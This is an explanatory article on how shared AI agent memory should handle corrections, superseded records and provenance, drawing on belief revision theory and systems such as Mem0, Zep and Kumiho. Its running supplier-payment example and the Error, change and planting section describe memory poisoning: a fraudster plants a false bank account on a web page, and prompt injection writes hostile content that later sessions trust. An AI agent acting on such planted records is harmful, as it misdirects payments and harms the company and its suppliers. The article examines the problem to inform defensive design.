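# When AI agents should overwrite what they remember: revision and provenance in shared memory

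## Shared agent memory and the ways a record can be wrong

Shared agent memory is a store of information that several AI agents write to and read from, often days or weeks apart. Companies use it to pass on what one agent learns about a customer, a codebase or a supplier to the agents that deal with it later. But some records are false, some go out of date, and some come from people who want an agent to do the wrong thing. Researchers disagree about when later evidence should replace an earlier record, what should happen to conclusions that agents have already drawn from the earlier record, and what information a store must keep about each record's source. Much of this disagreement is older than AI agents, and versions of it arose among logicians, database researchers and the builders of early reasoning programs.

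### Agents and why they need a store

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing between requests. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent by four parts: a goal, a generator that works out courses of action while the program runs, a persistent memory, and an interface for acting on the world and observing it. A bare language model doesn't meet this definition because it has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions.

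A model can see only its context window, which holds the instructions, conversation and tool results that fit into a single request. Its contents are lost when the session ends. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that spends an hour finding out which build setting a project needs, then has to find it out again in the next session.

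Bigger context windows help less than one might expect. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of long inputs, covers 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and scores fall as the input grows. Long contexts also cost more, up to seven times as much on leading open-weight models according to *You don't need long context* (2026). The same paper reports that agents that frequently compacted their history, replacing it with a shorter version, lost little or no accuracy on long tasks. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, is more worried about what repeated summaries drop. Du imagines an agent with 50 user interactions a day that is told on the first day never to call the production database directly. By the third round of summarising, that instruction is gone. Du didn't measure this, but the two claims are compatible, since a summary can keep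 what the current task needs and still lose a rare detail that matters three weeks later.

A context window, however large, does not carry over by itself between sessions or agents, so preserving information across them requires a store outside the model. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, on which replacing an agent's active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%.

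### From writing to action

A record is one stored fact, plan, summary or lesson. The simplest stores are folders of text files. In the worked example in *Memory tool*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model requests the contents of the memory folder, and the application returns a list of two files, one of guidelines and one of refund policies. The model opens the guidelines, which include addressing customers by their first name, and offers to draft a reply that follows them. It also writes its own notes as it works, because Anthropic gives it a standing instruction to assume that it could lose its context window at any moment.

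Other systems add a step between writing and reading. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes three model calls in Mem0, a widely used open-source framework. The first extracts facts from a conversation. The second compares each new fact with the five most similar facts in the store and decides whether to add it, update an old fact, delete one or do nothing. The third answers a question using five facts retrieved by similarity of meaning. Several of the rules in dispute are proposals for how the second call should handle new evidence. Jayaram and colleagues would give that call more options, including merging, superseding, quarantining and rejecting.

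The agent's action then feeds back into the store. In Du's formal description, the memory at the next step is a function of the current memory, the input, the agent's action, the result and any reward. The action depends on what the agent retrieved from the current memory, so a false record can shape an action, and the agent's note of that action becomes another record. As Du puts it, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

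### When the reader did not see the evidence

An agent working alone in a single session can check a doubtful note fairly easily, because the source document is often still in its context window. Agents lose this easy check when they use shared memory, a persistent store that more than one agent writes to and reads from. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose finding other agents use hours or days later in reports and automated workflows. Those agents see the finding as a line of text without having seen its source, and they may have no way to find out which agent did.

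Several kinds of writer could have produced that line. Jayaram and colleagues list the agent itself, a user, another agent, and an organisation that publishes rules, and they point out that a store can hold records from all of them without settling which takes precedence. Foster argues that a first-hand observation should be treated differently from a claim made by an untrusted agent. A reader can apply that distinction only if the record carries its provenance, meaning where it came from, who wrote it, what the writer derived it from and what has happened to it since. Searching by content does not supply provenance. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a proposal for shared memory that tracks provenance, notes that a score computed from the text alone cannot reveal which source a record derives from, or whether someone has since revoked that source. Margalit and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse"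 for cases where an agent retrieves a fact with no trace of its writer, source system or time.

Shared stores are already in commercial use. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lists Netflix and Rakuten as customers and reports that memory cut first-pass errors by Rakuten's agents by 97%. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, agents open a store as an ordinary folder, which they can read and write unless the developer chooses otherwise. A log keeps a version for every change and records which session made it, so a developer can trace a bad record afterwards. But an agent that opens the file during a task reads its current text.

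### An example with four agents

A company uses agents to pay its suppliers, and the agents share one memory. Agent A reads a signed contract that gives a supplier's bank account as 4471, and records the number in the shared memory. Agent B, which prepares payments, retrieves that record and writes a plan to pay the supplier's next invoice to 4471 without opening the contract. Later, agent C reads on a web page that the account is 9020, and records that. Agent D then looks the supplier up in the bank's registry and finds 6135.

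| Agent | What it read | What it wrote to the store |
|---|---|---|
| A | Signed contract | The supplier's account is 4471 |
| B | A's record | Pay the next invoice to 4471 |
| C | Web page | The supplier's account is 9020 |
| D | Bank's registry | The supplier's account is 6135 |

An agent that has to pay the invoice finds three account numbers and a plan. If the writers stored only what is in the right-hand column, the three numbers differ only in their digits. D's record of 6135 counts as verified evidence only if D also noted that it made the check itself, which source it used, and when.

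The store might not hold all three. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, and found that a filter against near-duplicates could reject a contradictory record before it reached the software that looks for contradictions. Such a filter might well treat A's and D's sentences as duplicates, since they differ by only four digits.

### Error, change and planting

Suppose that 6135 is the right account to pay today. That still leaves open how the other numbers got into the store.

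A's record may have been wrong from the start, because the contract had a misprint or because A misread it. Models also introduce errors when they write and rewrite records. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) follows records through repeated rewriting and documents a model turning someone's plan into an activity already under way. In an example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a customer has returned defective headphones and wants a refund, but in the faulty summary the customer is keeping them and asking for a replacement. Revision means changing a record because it was wrong about the situation it described.

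The record may also be wrong because the world has changed. The supplier may have banked at 4471 when it signed the contract and moved to 6135 afterwards, in which case A made no mistake. Changing the record is then an update, which theorists of belief change treat as a separate operation from revision.

A worse possibility is that a fraudster put the number 9020 on a web page, hoping a payment agent would read it. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory so that it affects later work, which can happen long after the attacker has gone. Foster attributes this weakness to agents interpreting web pages with the same machinery they use for their owners' instructions, so nothing structural separates an observation from a command. Anthropic warns developers that a prompt injection, which is text written to redirect any agent that reads it, could put malicious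 content into a store, and that "Later sessions then read that content as trusted memory."

Any of these histories could explain any of the numbers. The web page could be honest but not updated since the supplier last changed banks, and the contract could be forged. The stored text provides little evidence of which history is the true one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* inserts its drifted summaries by the same mechanism as its poisoned records.

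The right response depends largely on which history is true. If 4471 was always wrong, every payment sent there was misdirected, and someone should try to recover the money. If the supplier moved, the earlier payments were correct, and an auditor will want both the old number and the date of the move. If a fraudster planted 9020, replacing the number is the smaller part of the job, because everything else C took from that page is now suspect. Deleting the record would destroy evidence of the attack.

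### Why the payment plan stays wrong

B's plan is a derived record, one that an agent produced from other records by summarising, inferring or planning. Suppose D replaces 4471 with 6135 in the account record. The plan still lists 4471 as the account to pay, because B copied the number into it. An agent that carries out scheduled payments retrieves the plan, sees no reason to check the account record, and sends the money to 4471. The correction may also be harder to find than the record it should correct. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Always-On Agents* that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because it matches the search better.

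Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, call this the cascade update problem. They tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, on deletions, corrections and changes to the tools that agents rely on. Agents could still access between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records afterwards.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated conclusions left in memory affect an agent's answers. In each of 50 simulated episodes, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and drew conclusions from them before the experimenters corrected the errors. On 462 later questions, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% of the time when the experimenters removed it. When they replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, accuracy was 99.1%, so the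 outdated content caused most of the drop and the extra text had little effect.

Withdrawing every record downstream of a correction would remove some that are still correct. If B had also written that the company has some bank account on file for this supplier, that record would still be true after the correction. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, only about a quarter of the records downstream of a corrected fact needed repair. Finding the records that might need repair requires a justification, which is a stored link from a derived record to the records it rests on. *PLACEMEM* (2026), a design for agent memory, keeps such links so that an operator can see after a correction which items are no longer safe to reuse. In the *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) experiments, when a memory had kept a conclusion but dropped its source, the model confidently returned the old value even after a correction,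 because it had nothing left to recompute from.

A bad record can have consequences outside the memory store that editing the record can't undo, such as money already sent to 4471. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offered any mechanism for rolling back the effects of a bad record.

### Four questions that divide the rules

Anyone who designs a shared memory has to take a position, if only by default, on each of these:

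- Does newer evidence prevail? On one view it always does; the crudest version, last-write-wins, takes the most recently written value as current whatever its source. On the rival view the better-supported record prevails, whichever came first.
- Does the store keep the old record? Overwriting puts 6135 in place of 4471, whose earlier content is then lost. Supersession marks 4471 as no longer current and keeps it.
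- What happens to derived records? A system can leave B's plan alone until some agent notices the conflict. Or it can withdraw the plan when the record beneath it falls, which is the approach of truth maintenance systems, programs that track the reasons for each conclusion.
- What may a record of a given origin authorise? One answer is that agents may act on anything the store has accepted. The other is that origin sets a limit, so that a number from a web page could prompt a check of the registry but could never release a payment.

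A designer can combine these answers fairly freely. Anthropic's stores, for instance, show a file's edited text as the current version and also keep the earlier ones.

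## The view that new evidence always prevails: belief revision theory

The most fully developed argument for giving new evidence priority comes from logic and predates AI agents by decades. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. In their theory, called AGM after their initials, the reasoner gives the new information priority over everything it believed before and tries to give up few of its earlier beliefs.

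AGM asks for more than last-write-wins, because it covers the whole body of beliefs, including whatever follows from them.

### Belief sets and the eight postulates

AGM represents what someone believes as a belief set, K, which contains everything that follows logically from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) means all the logical consequences of X. If K contains "the supplier's account is 4471" and "the next invoice goes to the supplier's account", it also contains "the next invoice goes to 4471". It also contains endless trivia, more than any real reasoner could hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi responds that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, which goes well beyond what they have thought of.

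There are three ways to change a belief set. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p with all its consequences and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p contradicts K, expansion is a disaster, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction and the result contains every sentence in the language. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the result consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two:

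K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by "the account is 6135", the reasoner first removes whatever implies that it isn't, then adds the new number. AGM sets eight conditions, or postulates, that any acceptable method of revision has to meet, and more than one method can meet them.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
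| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The reasoner now believes p |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Nothing comes in except p and what follows from p and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p contradicts nothing, no belief goes |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can produce a contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | Wording makes no difference |
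| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Learning p and q together gives nothing beyond learning p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q fits with the result of learning p, learning both together gives at least as much |

Under the success postulate, new evidence always prevails, even when that evidence is doubtful or the old belief has excellent support.

The other idea behind AGM is minimal change: a reasoner should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Vacuity enforces this when the input contradicts nothing. When there is a contradiction, the postulates protect old beliefs much less than this principle suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that satisfies the revision postulates even though it discards everything except the input and its consequences whenever the input contradicts K. A memory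 store that used this method could lose its refund policies because of a correction to one bank account. Logicians have since proposed extra conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the input, and shown that these conditions are compatible with AGM.

### Three ways to accept 6135

Suppose the shared memory holds two beliefs, "the supplier has account 4471" and "the supplier has only one account". Together they imply that the supplier does not have account 6135. Agent D then reports that it does. Success requires the store to accept D's report, so at least one of the old beliefs has to go:

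- Keep the one-account rule and give up 4471. The supplier banks at 6135 and nowhere else.
- Keep 4471 and give up the rule. The supplier has both accounts, and agent B's plan to pay 4471 could still be fine.
- Give up both. The supplier has 6135, and the store holds no view on 4471 or on how many accounts there are.

All three satisfy all eight postulates, as do others. A supplier with account 6135 may have only that account, may also have 4471, or may also have some other account but not 4471. The postulates allow the reasoner to leave open any non-empty selection of these three situations, which makes seven permissible outcomes. One of them adds to the store the belief that the supplier has an extra account that no record mentions.

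In the 1985 paper, contracting a belief set by a sentence starts with the largest subsets that don't imply that sentence, which logicians call remainders. If we consider only the two stated beliefs, the remainders here are "4471" alone and "only one account" alone. A selection function chooses the remainders most worth keeping, and the contracted set contains the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share. If both are chosen, neither belief is kept, which is the third option above. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that the contractions built this way, called partial meet contractions, are exactly the ones that satisfy the basic postulates for contraction, but the theory doesn't supply the selection function.

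### Ranking what to give up

Gärdenfors proposed a ranking of beliefs called epistemic entrenchment. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and an agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. For instance, it should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature, because the law explains more.

The ranking has to respect logic. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since dropping q means dropping p too. A conjunction must be as entrenched as its less entrenched half, since giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of the two. If p is not a logical truth, a belief q survives contraction by p exactly when p is less entrenched than "p or q".

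The supplier example makes sense of that odd-looking condition. When the store removes "the supplier doesn't have 6135", it keeps the one-account rule if it holds "even if the supplier has 6135, it has only one account" more firmly than the sentence being removed. A company that requires its suppliers to register a single account might rank the two sentences that way. A company whose suppliers often keep accounts in several currencies probably wouldn't, and it would end up with both account numbers.

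Contractions based on such a ranking satisfy the two supplementary postulates for contraction as well as the basic ones, but the theory doesn't supply the ranking. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the main obstacles to building working systems, since AGM needs a preference ordering and gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. For a shared memory, getting that ordering is most of the problem. For example, the postulates don't determine whether a signed contract should be more entrenched than a web page.

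### Why the ranking has to be stored

The eight postulates relate one belief set to one input. After the change, the store needs a new ranking for the next input, but AGM places no condition on how the new ranking relates to the old one.

This matters because two stores can hold the same beliefs but revise them differently, and their current beliefs alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose both now hold 6135, but the next most plausible number is 4471, from the contract, in the first store and 9020, from the web page, in the second. If the bank then reports that its registry entry was a mistake, the first store falls back on 4471 and the second on 9020.

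Darwiche and Pearl (1997) therefore applied revision to the reasoner's whole state, the ranking as well as the beliefs. They added four postulates for learning p and then q:

- If q implies p, the resulting beliefs are the same as from learning q alone.
- If q contradicts p, the resulting beliefs are again the same as from learning q alone.
- If learning q alone would lead to believing p, then learning p first doesn't destroy that belief.
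- If learning q alone would not lead to rejecting p, then learning p first doesn't cause the rejection.

The idea behind them is that learning p should move the situations where p is true relative to those where it is false, without changing the order within either group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians have proposed many ways of doing this and disagree widely about which are adequate.

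The second of these postulates has an appealing consequence if we treat the one-account rule as beyond question, so that any two different account numbers contradict each other. If C writes 9020 and D then writes 6135, the store's beliefs end up the same as if C had never written anything. The alarming consequence is that if D checks the registry first and C reads the web page afterwards, the same postulate together with Success gives 9020, and D's check no longer affects the store's beliefs.

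### Learning about the world and learning that it changed

Belief revision theory assumes that the old beliefs and the new information describe the same situation. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguished that case from one in which the situation has changed.

The standard example of the difference between revision and update is a table with either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone reports that there is a book on the table, the listener revises their beliefs and concludes that there is no magazine. If the report is instead that someone has just put a book on the table, the listener should treat it as an update and conclude nothing about the magazine, which may have been there all along.

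Before the report, the listener considers two possibilities, a table with only a book and a table with only a magazine. Revision discards any possibility that doesn't fit the report, so only the book-only table remains. Update instead changes each possibility as the event would have changed it. The book-only table stays as it is, and the magazine-only table becomes a table with both. After an update, the listener is therefore certain of the book but unsure about the magazine.

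Update therefore breaks Vacuity. The report contradicts nothing the listener believed, so under Vacuity the listener would simply add it, and "no magazine" would follow. Running every change to a memory through AGM revision leads to this kind of false conclusion. For instance, if a store records that a supplier banks with exactly one of two banks, and then receives a report that the supplier has opened an account at the first, revision would wrongly rule out the second.

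One remedy Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed is to pair each sentence in the store with the time at which it is true. If the supplier has only one account at a time, "4471 in March" conflicts with "6135 in March" but not with "6135 in June". The time should be the one the record is about. The time at which an agent wrote the record is a poor substitute, because D might check the registry in June and find that the account has been 6135 since January, which would mean A's number was an error after all.

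### Stated beliefs and inferred ones

Belief sets are infinite, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Katsuno and Mendelzon rewrote the postulates to apply to a single formula that sums up everything believed. *Dynamics of Beliefs* presents their version as six conditions, which are equivalent to AGM's when the language is finite. A more radical change is to work with a belief base, a finite set containing only the beliefs that someone holds in their own right. Inferred beliefs are then lost when the beliefs that support them are removed.

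The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the benefit of the change with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob holds the first and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

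B's payment plan puts the company in Abe's position, because B stored "pay 4471" as a separate belief. If B had written "pay the invoice to whatever account is on file", the correction would have applied to the payment too. Belief base theory does not prevent this error, because it treats everything in the base as basic, and agents routinely store their inferences there. Truth maintenance systems handle this case.

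Belief bases also avoid AGM's most disputed condition on contraction, the Recovery postulate, which partial meet contraction on a base need not satisfy. Recovery requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. In one counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a historical novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. Recovery would then also restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, even though they came only from the novel.

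### What Park proves about Kumiho

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies belief base theory to Kumiho, a commercial memory system for agents. Each item in Kumiho's memory has a series of versions whose content is never edited, and movable tags mark which version is current. To revise an item, the system writes a new version, links it to the old one to show that it supersedes it, and moves the "current" tag. To contract, the system removes tags or marks the item as deprecated, so that ordinary searches no longer find it. The belief base is the content of all the tagged versions.

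Park offers proofs that these operations satisfy Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. (Closure doesn't apply to belief bases.) Park also offers proofs of two postulates designed for belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which allow contraction to remove a belief only if it helped to imply the unwanted one. Park deliberately rejects Recovery, since an operator can restore the old state by moving the tag back. All 49 automated tests of the postulates passed.

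Superexpansion and subexpansion remain open because Park doesn't construct an entrenchment ranking. Park considers three candidates: how recent a belief is, how many other beliefs depend on it, and a confidence score from a language model. None is obviously right, and Park suggests that different kinds of belief may need different rankings, such as recency for a user's preferences and evidential support for facts.

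The proofs hold for a very simple logic in which each belief is a triple of item, field and value, such as (colour preference, summary, "cool tones"). No triple implies or contradicts any other. Park uses this independence to prove Consistency for single triples, but it also makes "account: 4471" and "account: 6135" compatible in this logic.

It also causes a problem with Vacuity. In the paper's worked example, a user who liked warm tones now prefers cool ones, and Kumiho sensibly retires the old preference. But the two preferences don't contradict each other in this logic, so Vacuity requires the store to keep both. A rule that each field can have only one value, like the one-account rule in the supplier example, would fix the mismatch, but the logic in the proofs doesn't include such a rule.

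The proofs of Relevance and Core-Retainment also have a gap. When one version bundles several beliefs, contracting one of them removes the rest too. Both postulates allow a belief to be removed only if it could have helped imply the unwanted one, and Park concedes in the proofs that independent triples can't do this. Storing one belief per item, an option the paper describes, avoids the problem.

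The guarantees apply to free text only after an agent has turned its sentence into a title, a summary and other fields, and Park treats this step as an assumption outside the proofs. The agent also decides which existing item a new belief should revise. If A files its number under "supplier account" and D files its own under "registry check", both numbers stay current without violating any postulate. Extensionality covers only identical triples, so two agents who phrase the same fact differently may produce different ones.

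### Several agents, several sets of beliefs

The AGM postulates describe how a single agent revises its beliefs. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) extend them to a group of agents whose beliefs are represented together in one Kripke model, a map of possible situations with arrows showing which ones each agent considers possible. The input becomes "agent a believes p" instead of just p. The consistency postulate becomes two requirements. An agent that learns something consistent must end up with consistent beliefs, and the revision must not make any other agent's consistent beliefs inconsistent.

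The paper then tests three methods against the extended postulates. The first adds the new belief if it fits the existing beliefs. Otherwise, it wipes everyone's beliefs about the world and starts again from the input. This method satisfies every extended AGM postulate, which again shows how little those postulates do to preserve existing beliefs, but it fails the second Darwiche–Pearl postulate and a stronger condition called Independence. The second method leaves the other agents' beliefs about the world alone, but satisfies the first two Darwiche–Pearl postulates only in restricted cases. The third satisfies every postulate in the paper if the single-agent revision it builds on satisfies the classical ones.

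These results concern what agents believe about the world and set no conditions on what they believe about each other's beliefs. They also describe agents with separate beliefs better than they describe a shared memory. Under the extended Inclusion postulate, when D learns that the account is 6135, no other agent may gain a new belief about the account. This fits an agent such as B, which is working from a copy already in its context window and will go on believing 4471 until it receives new information. It doesn't fit a shared record, where one write changes what every later reader finds. Combining the beliefs of several agents as equals is a separate operation, called merging.

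### Deference to the input and missing sources

Fermé, in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, reports that Success has drawn more criticism than any other AGM condition except Recovery. Critics object that a reasonable person doesn't believe everything they hear. In a shared memory, Success creates a security problem, because anyone who can add the latest entry can decide what the memory contains.

Defenders can reasonably reply that "input" means information the reasoner has already decided to accept. Some versions of the theory make this explicit by adding a step before revision in which the reasoner may reject new information. On this reading, AGM describes what should happen after D's registry check has passed inspection, and C's web page never becomes an input, so new evidence prevails once it is verified. But the reasoner must then decide what to trust before the theory applies, and the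 eight postulates don't help with that decision.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the postulates more generally by arguing that they describe rational revision, so people who violate them show only that they are being irrational. This defence works against examples of human stubbornness, but it is much less convincing when following the postulate looks like the mistake, as when information from a web page replaces a bank's registry entry.

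The other main objection is that AGM does not represent provenance. As Camargo points out, a reasoner who revises by p comes to believe p and its consequences, but not "I was informed that p". Once the reasoner has revised by A's, C's and D's numbers, the only record of who supplied which is whatever the ranking happens to preserve.

A designer could address this by including the source in each sentence, so that the store holds "the contract gives 4471", "the web page gives 9020" and "the registry gives 6135". These sentences are consistent, so Vacuity applies and the store keeps all three, which helps anyone investigating later. But the payment agent still needs one number, and the conflict returns when it has to choose which source to believe.

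## Replacing old records or keeping them marked as superseded

After an agent decides that 6135 is the supplier's current account, it still has to choose whether to overwrite 4471 and 9020 or keep them as superseded records. Mem0 and Zep, two rival commercial memory systems, published designs in 2025 that favoured the newest fact, but Mem0 deleted the old fact while Zep kept it.

### The case for overwriting

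An agent paying an invoice needs the current account number. If the store holds only that number, the agent can't pick up an old one by mistake. The designer doesn't have to rely on the search step to rank the current record first, or on the model to use dates to identify it. The store also stays small, and each answer takes less compute because the model processes less text.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) measured these savings on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations with about 200 questions on each. Mem0's memory of a conversation took up about 7,000 tokens, against 26,000 for the conversation itself. The model read about 1,800 tokens of memory to answer a question, and 95% of answers arrived within 1.44 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when it read the whole conversation each time. Accuracy was 67% with Mem0 and 73% with the full text, and many companies would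 accept that loss for the speed.

Designers still have models overwrite or delete old records. *Uni-Mem* (2026), which trains a model to manage an agent's memory, gives that model an update tool that replaces a record's text but keeps its ID. A prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users, tells the model to delete memories that newer ones correct or contradict, but to delete as little as possible.

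### Mem0's write step in 2025 and now

The 2025 paper defines the four operations that Mem0's model chooses from when it compares a new fact with similar records:

- Add stores the fact as a new record, if no existing record means the same thing.
- Update fills out an existing record with complementary detail. In the published pseudocode, the new text replaces the old only if it contains more information.
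- Delete removes a record that the new fact contradicts.
- No operation leaves the store as it is.

In Mem0's pseudocode, each fact gets exactly one operation, and delete removes the old record without storing the new fact. If A writes the account number 4471 and D then contradicts it with 6135, the store ends up with no account number. The next agent to write a number succeeds, because there is no record left to contradict. The software that Mem0 actually ran may have behaved differently from the published pseudocode.

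The table shows how the account records change in the supplier example, assuming the model classifies every write correctly. The last column shows Mem0's current design, which never removes anything.

| After this write | Overwriting in place | Mem0's 2025 pseudocode | Mem0 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes 4471 | 4471 | 4471 | 4471 |
| C writes 9020 | 9020 | No number | 4471, 9020 |
| D writes 6135 | 6135 | 6135 | 4471, 9020, 6135 |

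Both overwriting columns end with the right number. But if an agent paid an invoice to 9020 before D's check, an investigator who later opens the store will find no sign that it ever held 9020.

Mem0 stopped overwriting old memories in 2026. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version makes a single model call, which can only add memories. In an example from Mem0's platform documentation, a user moves from New York to San Francisco and the store keeps both cities. The open-source version also stores the new fact beside the old one and relies on search to rank the current one first.

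Mem0's scores rose with the new version, from 71.4 to 92.5 on LoCoMo and from 67.8 to 94.4 on LongMemEval, another test of long-term memory. It's hard to say how much of this came from ending overwrites, because Mem0 also rebuilt its search and began storing what agents say. The largest gain, 51.8 points, was on questions about the assistant's own statements, which the old version often ignored. Questions about facts that had changed are more relevant to overwriting, and the score on those rose from 79.5 to 93.6.

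Results on a third benchmark, BEAM, are less encouraging. With a million tokens of history, the new Mem0 scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest score in ten categories. Keeping both sides of a conflict evidently does little to help an agent resolve it. Mem0 keeps the older record, but its documentation describes no mark to show that the record has been superseded.

### Zep's two time lines

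*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks facts as superseded. The system stores each incoming message unchanged, uses a language model to extract facts from it, and links every fact to the messages it came from. Each fact has four timestamps: when it became true in the world, when it ceased to be true, when Zep recorded it, and when Zep stopped treating it as current.

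In Zep, a language model compares each new fact with related stored facts. If the new fact conflicts with an old one over the same period, Zep sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. Customers can't edit a fact themselves, according to Zep's *Mem0 Migration*, a guide for people switching from its rival Mem0. They supply new data, and the system invalidates the old fact.

Suppose A records the contract on 3 March, two days after it took effect. C reads the web page on 10 April. The page gives no start date, so the store uses 10 April. On 2 June, D learns from the registry that the supplier has banked at 6135 since 1 May.

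| Account | True from | True until | Recorded | No longer current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 1 March | 10 April | 3 March | 10 April |
| 9020 | 10 April | 1 May | 10 April | 2 June |
| 6135 | 1 May | | 2 June | |

From the first pair of dates, an auditor can tell that the supplier's account on 20 May was 6135. The second pair shows that the store would have given an agent 9020 that day, which explains why a payment went astray. If the store had overwritten its records, it would hold only the latest number in June, and the auditor couldn't establish either fact with any confidence. And if the registry entry later turns out to be a clerical error, an operator using Zep can see what came before it and reinstate the right number.

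*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, credits this method with "maintaining a faithful history of state changes". The history in the table is wrong, though, because the supplier never used account 9020 and was still using 4471 until 1 May. Zep's published rule treats every contradiction as a change in the world, so a planted number becomes three weeks of the supplier's history. The format would allow a revision that retires 9020 without recording it as ever having been true, and extends 4471 to 1 May. But someone or something would have to recognise that 9020 was an error, and the rule has no step for that.

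Zep also gives newer information priority whatever its source, as AGM's Success postulate does. If C had read the web page last, Zep would treat 9020 as current. The usual tests rarely expose this weakness. On LoCoMo, last-write-wins tied with Bayesian updating, which weighs evidence, probably because nobody in those conversations tries to plant a false fact. Keeping 6135 in the store lets someone reverse the mistake, but only if they notice it before the payment goes out.

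Several newer systems also keep old facts but store them in different places. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes two of them. APEX-MEM only appends to its memory, and works out what has changed when it is asked a question. TOKI moves overridden facts into audit records, separate from the facts in ordinary use.

### What happens when models keep rewriting their notes

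Overwriting deletes the old text. More seriously, the new text may be faulty when a language model writes it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning problems. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle even after 50 rounds. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the decline came from updating the notes one solution at a time.

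In a further experiment, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could do at each update and measured its accuracy after 400 steps:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything, including rewriting notes in place | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
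| Write no notes and keep the raw attempts | 76.6% |

Removing only the ability to rewrite notes raised accuracy by 20.8 points, which is strong evidence against letting a model edit its own notes. But the table also gives some support to the other side. Models that could delete notes did 14 points better than models that could only add them, so keeping bad text out of the model's view helps. Hiding earlier notes while the model wrote new ones raised the add-only score by 20 points, so some of the harm comes from old notes shaping new ones, which can happen even in a store that never overwrites anything.

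More capable agents have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, full control over their own memory. All four improved at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from their peaks. GPT-5.5 finished at 68%, below the 78% it scored with no memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed above its starting point.

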